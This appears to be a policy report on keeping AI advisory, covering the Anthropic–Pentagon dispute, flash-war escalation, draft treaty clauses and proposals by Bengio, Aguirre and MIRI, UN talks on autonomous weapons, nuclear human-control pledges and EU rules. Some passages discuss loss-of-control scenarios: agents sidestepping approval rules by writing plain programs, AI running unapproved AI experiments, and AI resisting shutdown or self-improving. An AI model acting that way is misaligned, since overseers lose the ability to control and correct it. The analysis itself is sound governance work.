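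In February the government declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Huamani (2026) in *Judge*. The quick deal shows that the Pentagon had another supplier available, though the timing alone doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted uses that Anthropic had refused.

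Anthropic sued in March. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had punished the company for its criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* quotes her observation that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Observers expected the government to appeal, and a separate case over a second designation was still pending.

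The ruling protects a supplier from retaliation, but it doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy AI on the supplier's terms. In his June memorandum, Trump had already told agencies to prevent any company, through contracts or other means, from blocking or disabling an AI system the armed forces depend on. He also ordered them, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

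Anthropic kept its limits and won in court, but it could not make the military keep people in charge, because that would have required every capable supplier to refuse. Its limits also did not cover advisory uses. Claude was part of the system used to plan the Iran strikes, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have changed what happened at Minab.

### Flash wars and precise machines

Handing decisions to machines could also make wars start or spread by accident. This "flash war" argument is named after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push US share prices down by about 9% within minutes, before they mostly recovered. The crash was unplanned and came from programs reacting to one another faster than people could follow.

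Suppose two countries both have automatic systems that answer any attack with twice the force, and a faulty sensor causes one system to fire a single missile. If each reply takes 10 seconds, the tenth reply comes 100 seconds later and consists of 1,024 missiles. If people took half an hour over each reply, the same ten replies would take five hours, which would give one side time to phone the other. Two armies at the edge of war also have no shared authority that can switch off both systems, whereas a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone.

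Real commanders would be unlikely to choose such a crude rule, and might build in pauses or limits on force. A more serious problem is that neither side can test its system against the other's, because both keep their rules secret. Project Ploughshares asks whether control is meaningful if a person supervises a fleet of drones but can't intervene in real time. In a flash war, a human supervisor would help only if they understood the exchange before it ended.

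Supporters of autonomy reply that people also make terrible mistakes under pressure. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and the investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed staff. A machine doesn't panic, and an unmanned vehicle can hold its fire because it has no crew to protect. Albergotti compares autonomous weapons with self-driving cars, which sometimes cause horrific accidents but have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. Petraeus favours machines that act on very specific criteria set by people.

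Whether machines are more precise depends on the task. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer systems are probably better. But as Albergotti acknowledges, better accuracy can still result in more mistakes if it leads to more strikes. An army that makes 1,000 strikes and hits the wrong target 2% of the time makes 20 mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but the army makes 3,000 strikes, it makes 30 mistakes.

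Precision also doesn't rule out escalation. In the example above, only the first missile was an error, and every later one hit its intended target. A defence system can therefore fire fewer mistaken shots and still make war more likely, if its correct responses leave no time to discover the mistake that triggered them.

One recent incident came close to this even though the AI only advised and people were still in charge. The Arabic-language Wattan News Agency, summarising O'Connor's article, cites a CNN report that faulty AI-generated intelligence led the United States to believe a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces were already moving to make the ship submit to an inspection when officials discovered the error, and one source thought it had nearly started a war. The confrontation was avoided because ships move slowly and someone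 used the time to check the intelligence.

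## What exactly would a treaty have to forbid?

A ban on AI that acts by itself would not have prevented the scare over the Chinese cargo ship, because the AI only supplied intelligence and people gave the orders. But it would outlaw the automatic defences that give a warship a chance against a supersonic missile. To stop dangerous uses without banning valuable ones, negotiators have to choose carefully what the treaty regulates.

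### Five things to regulate

| The rule applies to | Sample rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's abilities | Nobody may build an AI that can do a month of expert work unaided | Very capable systems, whatever their makers call them | Simple systems with dangerous powers, such as a basic program that fires missiles |
| Its training | Nobody may train an AI with more than a set amount of computing | More capable models, before anyone can use them | Existing models, and new methods that need less computing |
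| Its permissions | No AI may have access to a bank account, a weapon or a power station | Systems like Yue's email agent | A person or another program that carries out whatever the AI recommends |
| The kind of decision | No AI may decide whom to kill, jail or dismiss | The gravest decisions, whatever software is involved | Harm from many small decisions, and uses that nobody thought to list |
| A named person's duty | A named officer must approve every strike and answer for it | Organisations where nobody takes responsibility | An officer who approves everything |

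Rules on abilities and training mainly affect the few companies that build leading models, while the other three kinds of rule affect everyone who uses those models. But a rule on abilities can't forbid AI agents while allowing AI advisers, because an AI that can plan a hospital's budget for a manager can also plan it without one. Developers also can't measure what a model can do until they have trained it, so they would learn that a system is forbidden only after building it.

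A treaty could restrict how models are trained instead of the amount of training, for example by forbidding developers to reward a model for finishing long tasks by itself. But the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that models become more like agents as developers make them more effective. If so, the rule would have to forbid much of what makes models useful.

Restricting an AI system's permissions comes closest to the idea of advisory AI. Under such a rule, a model would become illegal once it had a bank login, but its owner could add or remove the login in seconds.

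### A short program turns an adviser into an agent

In Karnofsky's scheme, working out an action and carrying it out are separate steps. This makes a ban hard to write, since anyone who has the adviser can add the second step with a program that asks the AI what to do next, does it, reports the result and asks again. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sums up such an agent in two lines of code, one that checks whether to continue and one that executes the next step. The model itself doesn't change, and the company that trained it may never learn of the addition.

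A treaty could forbid that program, but a clerk who types in whatever the AI recommends would produce the same result. Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes this possibility, in which people end up always following the tool's advice. An inspector who examined the clerk's software would find that it only gives advice, even though the AI in effect made every decision. A treaty therefore needs rules about how people review the advice, as well as limits on the software's permissions so that it can't bypass the reviewer.

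### Bengio's AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to change the AI itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent needs intelligence, goals, and *affordances*, meaning actions open to it, to be dangerous. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. Removing any one of the three should prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be highly intelligent but have no goals and very few affordances.

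The system would have two parts. One part proposes theories that could explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. The other takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right by averaging over the theories. If a doctor asked whether a drug would lower a patient's blood pressure, the system might return 70%. Each question has one correct probability given the theories, so a perfectly trained system could not give a different number to influence the doctor, though a real system would only approximate this.

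A user can still supply the goal that the Scientist AI lacks. Suppose a company asks how likely each of three plans is to double its sales, and the answers are 20%, 55% and 90%. A short program can pick the third plan and carry it out, and the combined system then has a goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users could turn their system into an agent in much this way, on purpose or by accident. They propose using a second copy of the system to block questions and answers that carry too high a probability of harm, but they add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties.

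Under the Scientist AI proposal, the AI would also check the actions of ordinary agents. That may be a good safeguard, but a strict advisory treaty would forbid it, because an AI would be approving actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does. The proposal is mostly a research plan. When the paper appeared, researchers had tried its methods only on short theories in specialised fields, with networks far smaller than the leading models.

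### Definitions of autonomy

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he is most concerned about systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but narrow and passive. Under his proposal, the more of these properties a system has, the more its developer would have to prove before releasing it. A system with all three would need approval before training, and then a guarantee that the risk of major harm was below a set level.

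So even a system with all three could be legal. Aguirre wants countries to jointly prohibit systems above a certain size, with limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP a second for running a system, where a FLOP is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication. No existing model had reached the training limit when the essay appeared. The speed limit is a response to AI that works too fast for people, but by Aguirre's conversion it would allow a system running on about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which no human reviewer could keep up with.

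Aguirre's definition of autonomy covers the short program. A system counts as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it carry out long tasks without much oversight, and as passive only if it stays passive "even under modest modification". But this definition also counts most good general advisers as autonomous. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, yet within weeks of its release in 2023, a free program called Auto-GPT was running it in a loop as an agent. Auto-GPT worked badly, so Aguirre may be right about GPT-4, but the same method works well with today's models.

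Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests, among other things, building systems that avoid answering questions about what to do. This would make them safer but much less useful as advisers.

Mitchell and colleagues base their definition on code. At the lowest of their five levels, a model only produces text. At the second it chooses between branches of a program, at the third it picks tools and settings, and at the fourth it decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the fifth it writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints". They oppose only this last level, because such a system could get around its limits in ways its developers never foresaw.

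Coding agents routinely write and run new code, so their legality under the definition would depend on how tightly someone had constrained them. The definition also leaves out some of the most dangerous machines, such as missile systems, which can shoot down an airliner without writing any code.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is broader. More than 900 people have signed it, including Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. It would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. It also rejects AI designed to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. But it doesn't limit AI to advice, because it allows people to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", and a company that handed every decision to agents could argue that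 it had made that choice.

The declaration's website reports a poll of 1,004 likely US voters, in which 80% preferred human control with strong oversight and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The only other answer was "not sure", so the poll doesn't measure how much progress people would give up for human control.

### A limit on training instead of agency

The most detailed draft treaty restricts training compute rather than trying to define an agent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The 10^24 limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's and less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

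The draft also restricts research into better training methods. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about two years a training run at the limit would achieve what now takes ten times as much computing.

Scher and colleagues focus on training because controlling how people use finished models would require more invasive measures. Their draft is therefore almost the reverse of an advisory treaty. It would let a company run its whole business with existing agents, and it explicitly protects uses such as self-driving cars, but it would ban training a much more capable general model, even one that only answered questions.

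One limit in the draft does come close to regulating agency. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a lower maximum of 10^23 FLOP for *post-training*, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot or an agent. This limit might not stop many developers from turning models into agents. If post-training takes about 0.1% of the computing, as Barak's "forklift" argument suggests, turning a model trained with 10^25 FLOP into an agent takes only a tenth of the permitted amount. Developers who rely more on post-training would reach the limit sooner.

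The draft also depends on being adopted early enough. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that once an AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work. If that counts as substantial automation, a treaty on training alone would come too late, and negotiators would again have to define what an AI may do.

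### Acemoglu's case for advisers

These proposals mainly address the danger that people will lose control of AI. In *Two models for agentic AI* (2025), an essay carried by the Oman Observer, the economist Daron Acemoglu gives reasons to prefer AI advisers even if agents do exactly what their owners want. He argues that people learn and find purpose by making decisions, and that they would do less of both if agents decided for them. He also expects an industry focused on autonomous agents to replace more workers, so that fewer people share in the gains.

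Acemoglu's most original argument is about bargaining. Suppose a part costs its maker €60 and is worth €100 to a car company. Any price in between benefits both, and human negotiators usually compromise, partly because few people have the nerve to refuse every offer. An AI agent could refuse ever to pay more than €61, and a maker with no other customer would have to accept. If the maker then used an agent that refused to take less than €99, there would be no sale, and the two companies would lose €40 that they could have shared. Acemoglu compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but both die if neither swerves.

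An AI adviser might recommend the same hard line, but a person could reject it. Acemoglu overstates the difference, since a company can already forbid a human negotiator to go above €61, and it can train an agent to compromise. But the argument is useful to supporters of a treaty because it doesn't depend on people being more accurate than AI. It is also a reason for a rule to bind both sides, because if only the buyer gave up its agent, it would still have to bargain with the seller's.

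### Testing a sample clause

None of these proposals is a simple rule that AI may only advise. A drafter who wanted one might begin with this sentence:

> No party shall allow an AI system to take an action with significant effects outside a test environment unless a named person, with the time, information and authority to refuse, has approved that action.

The word "significant" exempts thermostats and spam filters. A clerk who approves three hundred invoices with one click would not meet the requirement of time, information and authority.

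A navigation app would comply with a treaty that keeps AI advisory, because the driver decides whether to follow the route. It would still comply if 10,000 drivers each accepted a route through the same village, even though nobody approved the resulting traffic jam. A self-driving car would break the rule, because no passenger can approve its braking in time. Negotiators would probably exempt vehicles, and Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents of this kind might be safe enough. But an exemption for machines that steer themselves could also cover an armed drone on its way to a target, so the drafter would have to exclude weapons and define what counts as one.

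A coding agent may do anything in a test environment but needs approval before it changes software that people rely on. Requiring approval for each command would bring back the stream of requests that users approve almost every time. Negotiators might therefore let a person approve a whole plan, but a plan to "improve the website" could cover almost anything. The agent could also get around the rule without using an exception, by writing an ordinary program, with no AI in it, that pays every invoice below €5,000. After a single approval from a person, the program would pay invoices for years in the way an AI had decided.

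A trading algorithm breaks the rule because it places orders faster than anyone could approve them. An exception could let a person set limits in advance, such as which shares the program may trade and how much it may lose in a day. These limits would control one firm's losses but might not prevent another flash crash like the one in 2010. The drafter also has to decide whether a program that follows a fixed formula counts as AI. Including such programs would extend the treaty to a great deal of ordinary business software, but if they are exempt, a firm can get around the treaty by having an AI rewrite the formula every night and a person sign it every morning.

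A missile-defence system would break the rule whenever its crew had only 4 seconds to decide whether to fire. No navy is likely to give up that defence, so the treaty would need an exception for intercepting incoming missiles. Careful drafters would limit the exception to unmanned targets, and to an area and period that a commander had chosen. But the system itself would classify the targets, so the exception would have covered the Patriot shots that killed three airmen in 2003, when the system mistook their aircraft for missiles.

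The clause's worst failure is that it lets an AI run AI experiments without approval. Such an AI trains and tests models on its own company's computers, so it has no significant effect outside a test environment, even if it produces a far more capable successor. The drafter could also require approval for training new models. But with 30,000 agents at work, a company like Anthropic would need either many reviewers or an exception for small experiments, and an AI can learn a lot from thousands of small experiments. Companies would also fight hardest for an exception here, because they expect an early lead to last.

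*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* addresses the same danger by rejecting AI that can "autonomously self-improve", but it doesn't specify how much human direction would be enough. In the recent Anthropic project, a person set the direction and agents designed every experiment. One could reasonably argue either way about whether that was enough human direction.

With these exceptions, the sample clause would mainly cover serious decisions that leave time for thought, such as whether to bomb a building or cut off a city's electricity. This is much narrower than a general rule that AI may only advise, but still worth having. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980, US computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error. A person appears to have approved the strike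 at Minab, so only the requirement of adequate time and information could have made a difference there.

### The case against a ban

Even a well-drafted ban would mean losing some of the benefits of agents, probably including some economic growth. Aguirre expects tools to provide almost everything people want from AI, but admits that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He argues that waiting is still better than rushing, because if people later learn to build more powerful AI safely, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards", although people who die before then would not.

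This disagreement depends on how many lives would be lost if a ban delayed cures, and on how much the ban would reduce the chance of human extinction. Suppose a ban caused cures that would save 10 million lives a year to arrive ten years later. The delay would lead to 100 million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the ban would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 1.25 percentage points to save as many lives on average, without counting future generations. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task. If they are right, a ban could plausibly reduce the risk by 1.25 points, but one that let AI experiments continue might not.

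A ban would also preserve human error. As Mitchell and colleagues note, people can treat similar cases differently because they are hungry, tired or in a bad mood, although language models are inconsistent too. Some who disagree with them hope that very capable AI would make up for human irrationality. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such an AI.

Road traffic is the clearest example of the harm human error can do. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If self-driving cars could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a treaty that banned them would lead to 120,000 avoidable deaths a year. This is a strong argument for exempting self-driving vehicles, whose accident rates can be compared with those of human drivers. The argument is weaker for military targeting or AI research, where a single mistake could be catastrophic and there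 is no comparable safety record.

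## What have states agreed about human control so far?

No treaty limits AI in general to an advisory role. States have agreed on narrower texts about autonomous weapons, nuclear launches and automated decisions about individuals. The binding rules already in use are mostly European and cover matters such as loans and job applications. More countries support the texts on weapons, but those texts create no new obligations.

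| Text | What it calls for | Who supports it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' elements on autonomous weapons (September 2026) | Enough human judgement and control to comply with the laws of war | The expert group, by consensus | None |
| Biden–Xi statement (November 2024) | People decide whether to use nuclear weapons | United States and China | None |
| UN resolution on nuclear AI (December 2025) | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems | 118 states, with 9 against | None |
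| Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation | No purely automated decisions with serious effects on a person, with exceptions | EU | Binding since 2018 |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | High-risk systems that people can oversee and stop | EU | Binding, but with a delayed start |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Adequate oversight, suited to the risk | Signatories in Europe and beyond | Binds states that ratify it, once in force |

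### Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It works through protocols, additional agreements that cover particular weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists several of these weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Many governments and campaigners want another protocol for autonomous weapons.

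According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2021 the group failed to agree on any recommendations. In *From “constructive ambiguity” to unambiguous destruction*, Acheson (2021) blamed this failure on the states developing autonomous weapons.

In 2023 the parties asked the group to write "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or voluntary guidelines, so states that disagreed about which they wanted could still work on the same text. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September 2026.

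An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology that together can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to qualify, since the draft doesn't exclude a weapon just because a person set its target parameters in advance.

On the last day, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the final definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. This appears to prevent a state from exempting a weapon that can choose its own targets by promising that a person will choose them.

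He also distinguished between specifying a kind of target and specifying a particular one. If soldiers tell a weapon to attack any tank it finds, it still counts as autonomous, because it picks the tank. It doesn't count as autonomous if the soldiers have identified one particular formation themselves. A drone that follows a target its pilot has marked therefore probably falls outside the definition.

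The December 2025 draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. These prohibitions add little, because those laws already rule out attacks with such weapons.

The newer part of the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It says states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and should stop it from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement. They should also try to prevent automation bias. But the draft doesn't require anyone to approve each attack, so a commander could set the limits in advance and let the weapon choose its targets for hours.

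### What the group removed to reach consensus

Under the December draft, states were also to refrain from making, buying or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. In den Bosch dropped a paragraph on this subject the day before the group adopted its report. According to the transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have suggested that states' existing legal duties were optional. No verb was acceptable to everyone, so he left the matter for possible future negotiations.

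Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text also lost its references to the design and development of weapons, ethics, predictability, reliability and explainability. The transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* shows that, a week later, France listed limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission among the missing elements. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

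States also interpret the surviving words differently. Before the group adopted the text, Türkiye stated for the record that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant, direct human control of a weapon. Russia said that human control was important but that each state should choose its form. On that reading, an army that had a person approve every strike and an army that only had a person switch the weapon on could both comply.

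The definition may turn out to be the most useful result, because negotiators of any future protocol can at least start from a common account of what they are regulating. The American delegate said that agreement on a definition had "long eluded us", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had urged states not to weaken the version in the July draft.

Like the Pentagon's directive, the definition leaves out AI advisers such as Maven. The draft had required people to verify AI-selected targets, but American and Russian diplomats removed that requirement. It would have come closer to addressing what went wrong at Minab.

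### Outvoted in New York, able to block in Geneva

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. The next resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3. It did not include a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which Human Rights Watch attributes to a few states, notably the United States.

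By December 2025 the United States was voting against the resolution itself, which asked the CCW parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine states that abstained, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. Such a resolution is a recommendation, so the states that opposed it remained free to ignore it.

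The CCW parties, who meet in Geneva, can adopt a decision only if none of them objects. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 of the 128 parties, a majority, in favour of negotiating a binding instrument. By November, around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. They would have won a vote easily, but they did not have consensus.

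Consensus helps supporters of a treaty because the states most likely to use these weapons stay in the talks and have to approve any agreement. It also gives opponents some reason to compromise, because if the CCW talks collapsed, the majority might write a treaty in another forum, where Russia couldn't block it. Russia told the September meeting that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive, and India warned against parallel sets of rules.

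The parties arrived at the Review Conference in November 2026 with different demands. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, wanted those negotiations finished in one year. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. Türkiye had already said that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

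Procedural objections also slowed the talks. In 2024, Russia agreed to confirm the rules for the annual CCW meeting only if the parties restricted observers, so they met informally instead (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024). At the Review Conference, Russian objections again forced the cancellation of several formal meetings (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). The final negotiations ran past four in the morning on 21 November.

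The parties gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal status. To elaborate an instrument is to draft one, and the term can apply to voluntary guidelines as well as treaties. Supporters of a treaty got a deadline much closer to one year than to five, and a mandate to produce more than another list of elements. The United States, Russia and Israel avoided any commitment to make the result binding.

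Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to A News. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on the rest. The campaigner Beatrice Fihn described the decision in Africanews as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

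Nakamitsu is right that the path is open, but any party can still block it in 2028. Even if nobody does, a protocol binds only the states that join it, so the United States or Russia could let others adopt one and then stay out. Armies also have two more years to build their forces around autonomous weapons, which will make a ban harder to accept. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. Panama proposed cutting the meetings to five days if the parties only repeated the old mandate.

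### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is not legally binding, but it is a rare case of the two leading AI powers accepting the same limit on what AI may decide.

A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a broader text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the systems that states use to command and communicate with their nuclear forces. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons.

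The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it. So did the United States, Britain and France, which had all made similar promises.

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of all three governments, gives one reason for opposing the text, that it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. It also repeats their commitment to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use.

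Their complaint has some merit. The resolution mentions AI's benefits mainly for disarmament, such as verification, but doesn't mention that AI might help officers recognise a false alarm. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), from the same week as the explanation of vote, argues that AI will give commanders a better picture of events and so reduce unintended harm.

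But the omission seems too small to explain a vote against a principle that all three governments accept. They probably cared more about who would set the rule. A government that makes its own pledge chooses the words and decides what they mean, but here the words were chosen by an assembly made up mostly of countries without nuclear weapons. The assembly also asked for published doctrines and put the subject on its agenda for the following year. In the same statement, the three governments objected to several other resolutions on nuclear disarmament.

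The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* supports this reading for the United States. The U.S. delegation opposed a related resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime", and the association considers the U.S. vote on the nuclear resolution consistent with that outlook. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) also cites the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as a limit on what the nuclear resolution can achieve.

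The pledges also differ in what they cover. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI system reported, from radar and satellite data, that 200 missiles were on their way, a president with ten minutes to respond and no other source of information would make the decision but could hardly judge whether it was right. That would still satisfy the Biden–Xi statement. The British, French and American pledge is better on this point because it also covers actions that inform the decision, although "involvement" could mean as little as an officer passing on the AI's report.

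Countries without nuclear weapons can repeat the demand for human control but can't enforce it. At a conference in December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

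### Why leaders made this promise and not others

India has endorsed the same principle. In October 2026 its representative told a UN committee that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have therefore promised or endorsed human control over nuclear use. The United States and China have no comparable agreement about conventional air strikes.

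One reason is that nuclear decisions are rare. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day. A leader could spend ten minutes on a single nuclear decision, but spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 air strikes would take about 167 hours.

Speed also matters less in deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons than in missile defense. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can survive an attack, find out what happened and still retaliate, whereas a ship's crew with 4 seconds to stop a missile may not survive a delay. A mistaken nuclear launch would also be far worse than a late one. Leaders have a selfish reason to agree to human control as well, because no president wants a general or a machine to start a nuclear war without permission.

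A missile fired from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and a country that expects to lose its land-based missiles may want to launch them before then. The Soviet Union built a system, known in the West as Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed its leaders. If AI made submarines easier to find, waiting would become more dangerous, and countries would have more reason to decide quickly.

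The nuclear pledges are good evidence that rivals can accept human control when it puts them at little disadvantage, but weak evidence that they would accept it in air defence or AI research, where waiting for a person to decide may mean losing a ship or their lead in research.

### European rules on decisions about people

Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Examples include the automatic refusal of a loan and the automatic rejection of a job application that no one has read.

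The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene, so Article 22 often provides for human involvement only after the automated decision, and only if the person asks for it.

Companies could also use the word "solely" to avoid the rule by adding a clerk who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores predicting whether people would repay their debts, which banks used when deciding on loans. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it.

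This ruling is a useful precedent for drafting a treaty that keeps AI advisory. The court considered how far the advice determined the outcome, so a person's formal approval was not enough to make the software an adviser. Negotiators could apply the same test to a commander who accepts nearly every target that an AI proposes. They would need records of how people used the advice, and armies are much less likely than banks to provide them.

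Article 22 protects individuals from automated decisions about them, so a coding agent or an AI that runs experiments would normally fall outside it. Governments can also loosen it. Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU, but passed a law in 2025 that allows most such decisions to be made without a person if there are safeguards, including human intervention on request. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make it clearer when companies may automate a decision.

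Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, notice when they go wrong, override their output and stop them. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, lending, policing and the courts as high-risk. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing these systems be able to stay aware of automation bias.

For most of these systems, a person on the loop is enough. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to pick out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. For other systems, a company can comply by making oversight possible. Green found that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies call for, which is a reason to doubt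 that this will be enough.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The Commission argued for a delay because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to Maven or a Patriot battery even if a European army used them.

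The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Under Article 8, parties must ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks.

The convention falls far short of a promise to keep AI advisory. Article 8 doesn't require a person to do the overseeing, and each government decides what oversight is adequate. The convention excludes national defence and lets each party choose how to address the risks from private companies. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it, and signing alone doesn't bind a state to carry it out. These compromises made the convention easier for countries with very different laws to sign,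 but they leave little that would stop a company from replacing its decision-makers with AI.

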